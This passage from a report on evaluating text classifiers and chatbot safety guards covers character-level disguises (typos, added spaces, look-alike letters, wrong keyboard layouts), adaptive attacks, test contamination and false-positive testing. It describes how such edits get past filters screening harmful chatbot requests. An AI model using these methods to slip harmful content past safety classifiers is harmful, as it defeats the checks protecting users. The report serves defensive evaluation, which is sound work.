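| Spam detected, typos | 85% | 84% |
| Spam detected, added spaces | 75% | 74% |
| Spam detected, digits for letters | 70% | 90% |
| Spam detected, look-alike letters | 20% | 92% |
| Average of the four edits | 62.5% | 85% |
| Informal harmless messages flagged | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Front end A is more accurate on clean text, but it is the worse choice if senders disguise their words. B detects more spam overall once about 8% of spam messages contain these edits, split equally among the types. The gap is much larger if senders can choose which edit to use, because A then stops at most 20% of the spam and B at most 74%.

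The last row shows that B flags eight more of every 1,000 informal harmless messages, perhaps because the new step turns product codes or slang into suspicious words. The developer could restrict digit repair to cases where the resulting word is on a word list, then rerun the whole test.

### Random typos and single averages

Testing with random typos underestimates how easily a sender can evade a filter. The word-count filter from the beginning misses "Claim your free prize now!" only if the misspelled word is "prize". That word contains 5 of the message's 21 letters, so a test that replaces one letter at random would give a detection rate of 76% for this message. A sender who deliberately misspells "prize" gets through every time. Even if the sender edits each copy at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one of ten gets through.

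Testing with a single set of random typos can also give a misleading result by chance. Ganesh and colleagues found that typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 1.3 points, while other competitive models lost 6.9 to 26 points. They used one random set of typos on 500 requests, so a 1.3-point drop is six or seven requests. They warn against reading the result as a general guarantee.

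An average score across types of edit can hide one that the classifier handles badly. Teja and colleagues trained a detector of AI-written text on edited examples. Its AUC was about 0.998 on simple character edits and 0.967 on look-alike letters. On mixed character edits, it caught only 59.3% of AI-written texts at a 1% false positive rate.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a similar spread for a small model that screens Russian and English requests to chatbots. The model missed 12.3% of edited harmful requests on average, but 30.7% of those rewritten informally.

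### Tests that match the defence too closely

A defence looks complete if the test contains only the edits it was built to handle. Oblakov and colleagues found this out by accident. They trained an early version of their model on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which they simulated with a conversion that turned certain Cyrillic letters into punctuation marks. The conversion in their test left five of those letters unchanged, and this small difference was enough to make the model miss 67.5% of the harmful requests edited this way. After they matched the two conversions and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%. The improvement is hard to interpret because several things changed at once and the model had now been trained on the exact edit used in the test.

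*BERT-Defense* found a larger gap of this kind. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, trained to undo inserted, deleted and swapped letters, did poorly on missing spaces, look-alike characters and spellings that imitate a word's sound.

Test texts can also end up in the training data. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, a public Polish safety test, were in the training data of their classifier, Baszta. Baszta detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 of 0.997, and its score did not drop on an adversarially edited version of the test, most of which was also in its training data. The researchers discarded both results. A developer can search for such overlaps by comparing texts after normalisation, since a disguised copy otherwise looks like a new text.

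It also helps to keep one test set unused until the model is finished. Oblakov and colleagues' model flagged 4.3% of harmless chatbot replies in the set they had used during development, but 40 of 71 (56.3%) in a reserved set. The reserved replies continued role-play scenarios, which the development set probably covered poorly.

### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and chooses edits likely to get past the front end and the classifier together. Many weaker tests reuse texts that fooled an undefended classifier, so passing them shows only that the defence stops attacks designed for a different system. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of image and text classifiers, cites work by Carlini and Wagner in which many apparent defences failed against adaptive or better-tuned attacks. It therefore treats simple preprocessing as a partial remedy.

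The apparent success of typo correctors and word clusters against character edits depended on the rules of their original tests. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that relaxing a single rule raised the success rate of attacks on the *Robust Encodings* clusters from 0.96% to 98.09%. The guarantee in *Robust Encodings* did not cover the edits that this change allowed.

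The same paper presents training on attacked examples as more promising. It reduced the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but also lowered accuracy on clean text from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training and the test used the same attack, so a different search for edits might succeed more often.

Published attack tools can also be out of date. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) notes that TextAttack, a widely used toolkit, contained only attacks developed before 2021. A developer can start with such a toolkit, but someone who knows the front end should also look for gaps in it, using a private copy of the system. The security specialists who read the code of Meta's normaliser looked for gaps by hand, and normalisation gave almost no benefit on the texts they produced.

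### Thresholds set without harmless text

Górski and colleagues first chose Baszta's thresholds using Gadzi Język, the collection of harmful requests in Polish. For each category, they fitted a threshold and a temperature, dividing the raw score z by the temperature before applying the sigmoid. Nearly all the requests involved crime and none were harmless, so there was almost no penalty for flagging too much.

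The fit gave the crime category a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025. A typical safe text had a z of about −3.3. Dividing by 4.3 gives −0.77, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.3, far above the threshold. With these settings, Baszta flagged every safe text as crime.

The problem did not show in the scores on Gadzi Język. Micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories, was 0.929 on the held-out test set. A program that always answered only "crime" would have scored 0.910.

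Górski and colleagues then refitted the same model on a balanced collection in which more than a third of the texts were safe. The crime temperature fell to 0.65 and the threshold rose to 0.20, so the typical safe text now scored about 0.006.

| Source of the thresholds | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1, balanced texts | Macro F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadzi Język | 100% | 0.742 | 0.700 |
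| Balanced collection | 5.5% | 0.952 | 0.496 |

The usable settings lower macro F1 on the harmful requests by 0.204. Górski and colleagues conclude that no single setting both keeps false positives low and beats Bielik Guard, a competing Polish classifier, on those requests.

The 5.5% may also be optimistic, because the balanced texts resemble the training data and a few appear in it. At the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 85.5% of posts that moderators of a Polish social site had left online, many of which contained profanity. The harmless texts in a test should therefore come from the service that will use the classifier.

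### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short texts that all check one ability. *HateCheck* (2020) applies the idea to hate-speech detectors, and *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists the 29 HateCheck tests in 11 classes. Five tests cover spelling variations such as missing letters, digits in place of letters, and swapped adjacent letters. The test for swapped letters has 133 sentences, with changes such as "haet" for "hate". Because the sentences are otherwise simple, a developer can compare the results with those for the correct spelling and attribute most of the difference to the edit.

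Other tests contain harmless sentences with similar words, including 173 that quote a hateful statement to condemn it. If a repair step raises both the detection rate on misspelled hate and the false positive rate on these sentences, the classifier may simply be flagging more text overall.

Tests of altered spelling need adapting to each writing system. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has separate ones for Arabic and Mandarin, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) includes tests in Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese where letters are omitted or replaced with digits.

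On the 3,815 cases of the Polish version, Baszta recognised only 41% of hateful sentences with added spaces. It recognised only 30% of sentences in which a slur was the only sign of hate, so spelling was not its only weakness. Górski and colleagues tested their clean-up step only on Gadzi Język, so it is unknown how much the step would improve the 41%.

The overall scores on this test are misleading. Bielik Guard had a higher F1 for hate than Baszta (0.767 compared with 0.644), but it wrongly flagged 66.1% of the harmless cases, while Baszta flagged 33.4%. Baszta's figures imply that about 70% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.83, higher than either classifier's. Functional tests are useful for finding individual weaknesses, which a single score for the whole set doesn't show.

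### False positives on dialect and informal spelling

Toxicity classifiers can treat dialects unequally before anyone adds a repair step. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five datasets. *How AI Fails* (2025) found a higher false positive rate for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

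Part of the problem is in the labels, which normalisation and tokenisation can't correct. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect.

Normalisation could help or harm dialect writers. Changing "dat" to "that" removes a spelling that the classifier may have learned to associate with abuse. But a corrector whose dictionary lacks "hella", Californian slang for "very", might change it to "hell". None of these studies measured how normalisation affects dialect writers, so a developer has to test it by running the same harmless messages through the classifier with and without each normalisation step.

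Light character clean-up appears safe for ordinary English. In *NormDetect*, the Binoculars detector flagged 7 of 7,521 human documents both with and without it. The documents included Reddit posts, but the paper gives no separate results for second-language writers. Earlier studies it cites found that AI-text detectors flag these writers' work unevenly. The result is also weak evidence about the safety of spelling correction, which changes far more words.

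Such comparisons need many texts from each group. *NormDetect* required the upper 95% confidence limit for the false-positive rate to be at most 1% in every section. A section of 1,000 documents would pass with four flagged, since the limit would be 0.91%, but a fifth would raise the limit to 1.05%. With only 100 dialect messages, the limit would be about 3% even if the classifier flagged none.

The results from Oblakov and colleagues are a reason for caution about training on edited text. Their model flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests and 13.9% of edited harmless ones. Part of that difference comes from the choice of requests, because the model flagged 5.3% of the second group even before they were edited. The highest rate was 26.2%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake Russian speakers often make.

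Oblakov and colleagues edited both harmful and harmless training examples, which should keep a model from treating every odd spelling as a warning sign. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, they repeatedly caught more disguised harmful requests but flagged more disguised harmless ones, or flagged fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones. They didn't test an otherwise identical model without edited examples, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed. Models without such training can also flag harmless text more often when it is disguised. In the Chinese tests by Wang and colleagues, disguising characters in benign texts raised the share that models classified as harmful by 5.6 percentage points.

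### Monitoring after release

A classifier that does well on a benchmark can do badly on real messages, most of which are harmless. Górski and colleagues cite a test by Bielik Guard's developers, who measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, on 3,000 prompts from real users. Precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. On a public test in which 44% of the prompts were harmful, HerBERT-PL-Guard had scored far higher than Bielik Guard, with an F1 of 0.816 against 0.475. Only a few per cent of the real prompts were harmful, so even a modest false positive rate produced more wrong flags than right ones. The classifiers also cover different categories of harm, which makes the comparison less exact.

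Customers can monitor a commercial filter by sending it test messages. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services. The false positive rate of Google's Perspective API ranged from 1.2% to 42.3%, depending on the dataset. On subtly hateful statements, it ranked texts well (AUC 0.829) but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, so its threshold was probably too high for such statements. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated two of their three experiments a few months later, but they warn that the services can change. Their audit didn't cover disguised spelling, but a customer could test for it by adding edited messages to a fixed test set and sending the set to the service every month.

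If the developer runs the filter, the front end can record how often each repair rule changes a message and the number of characters per token. A sudden change in either may reveal a new disguise. People also need to label samples of flagged and unflagged messages. If one unflagged message in 1,000 is spam, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one, so it helps to take extra samples from messages with many repairs or unusually short tokens.

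Human review remains necessary for hate speech in particular. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open models, Perspective API and GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. It concludes that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. Some errors depended on context or spelling.

The mix of edits in the test set also needs updating because disguises come and go, as the phishing campaign with zero-width characters did in 2026. Before writing a rule for a new disguise, the developer can add examples of it to the test set, along with harmless messages that the rule might damage. The older tests should stay in the set because a new rule can break an earlier one.
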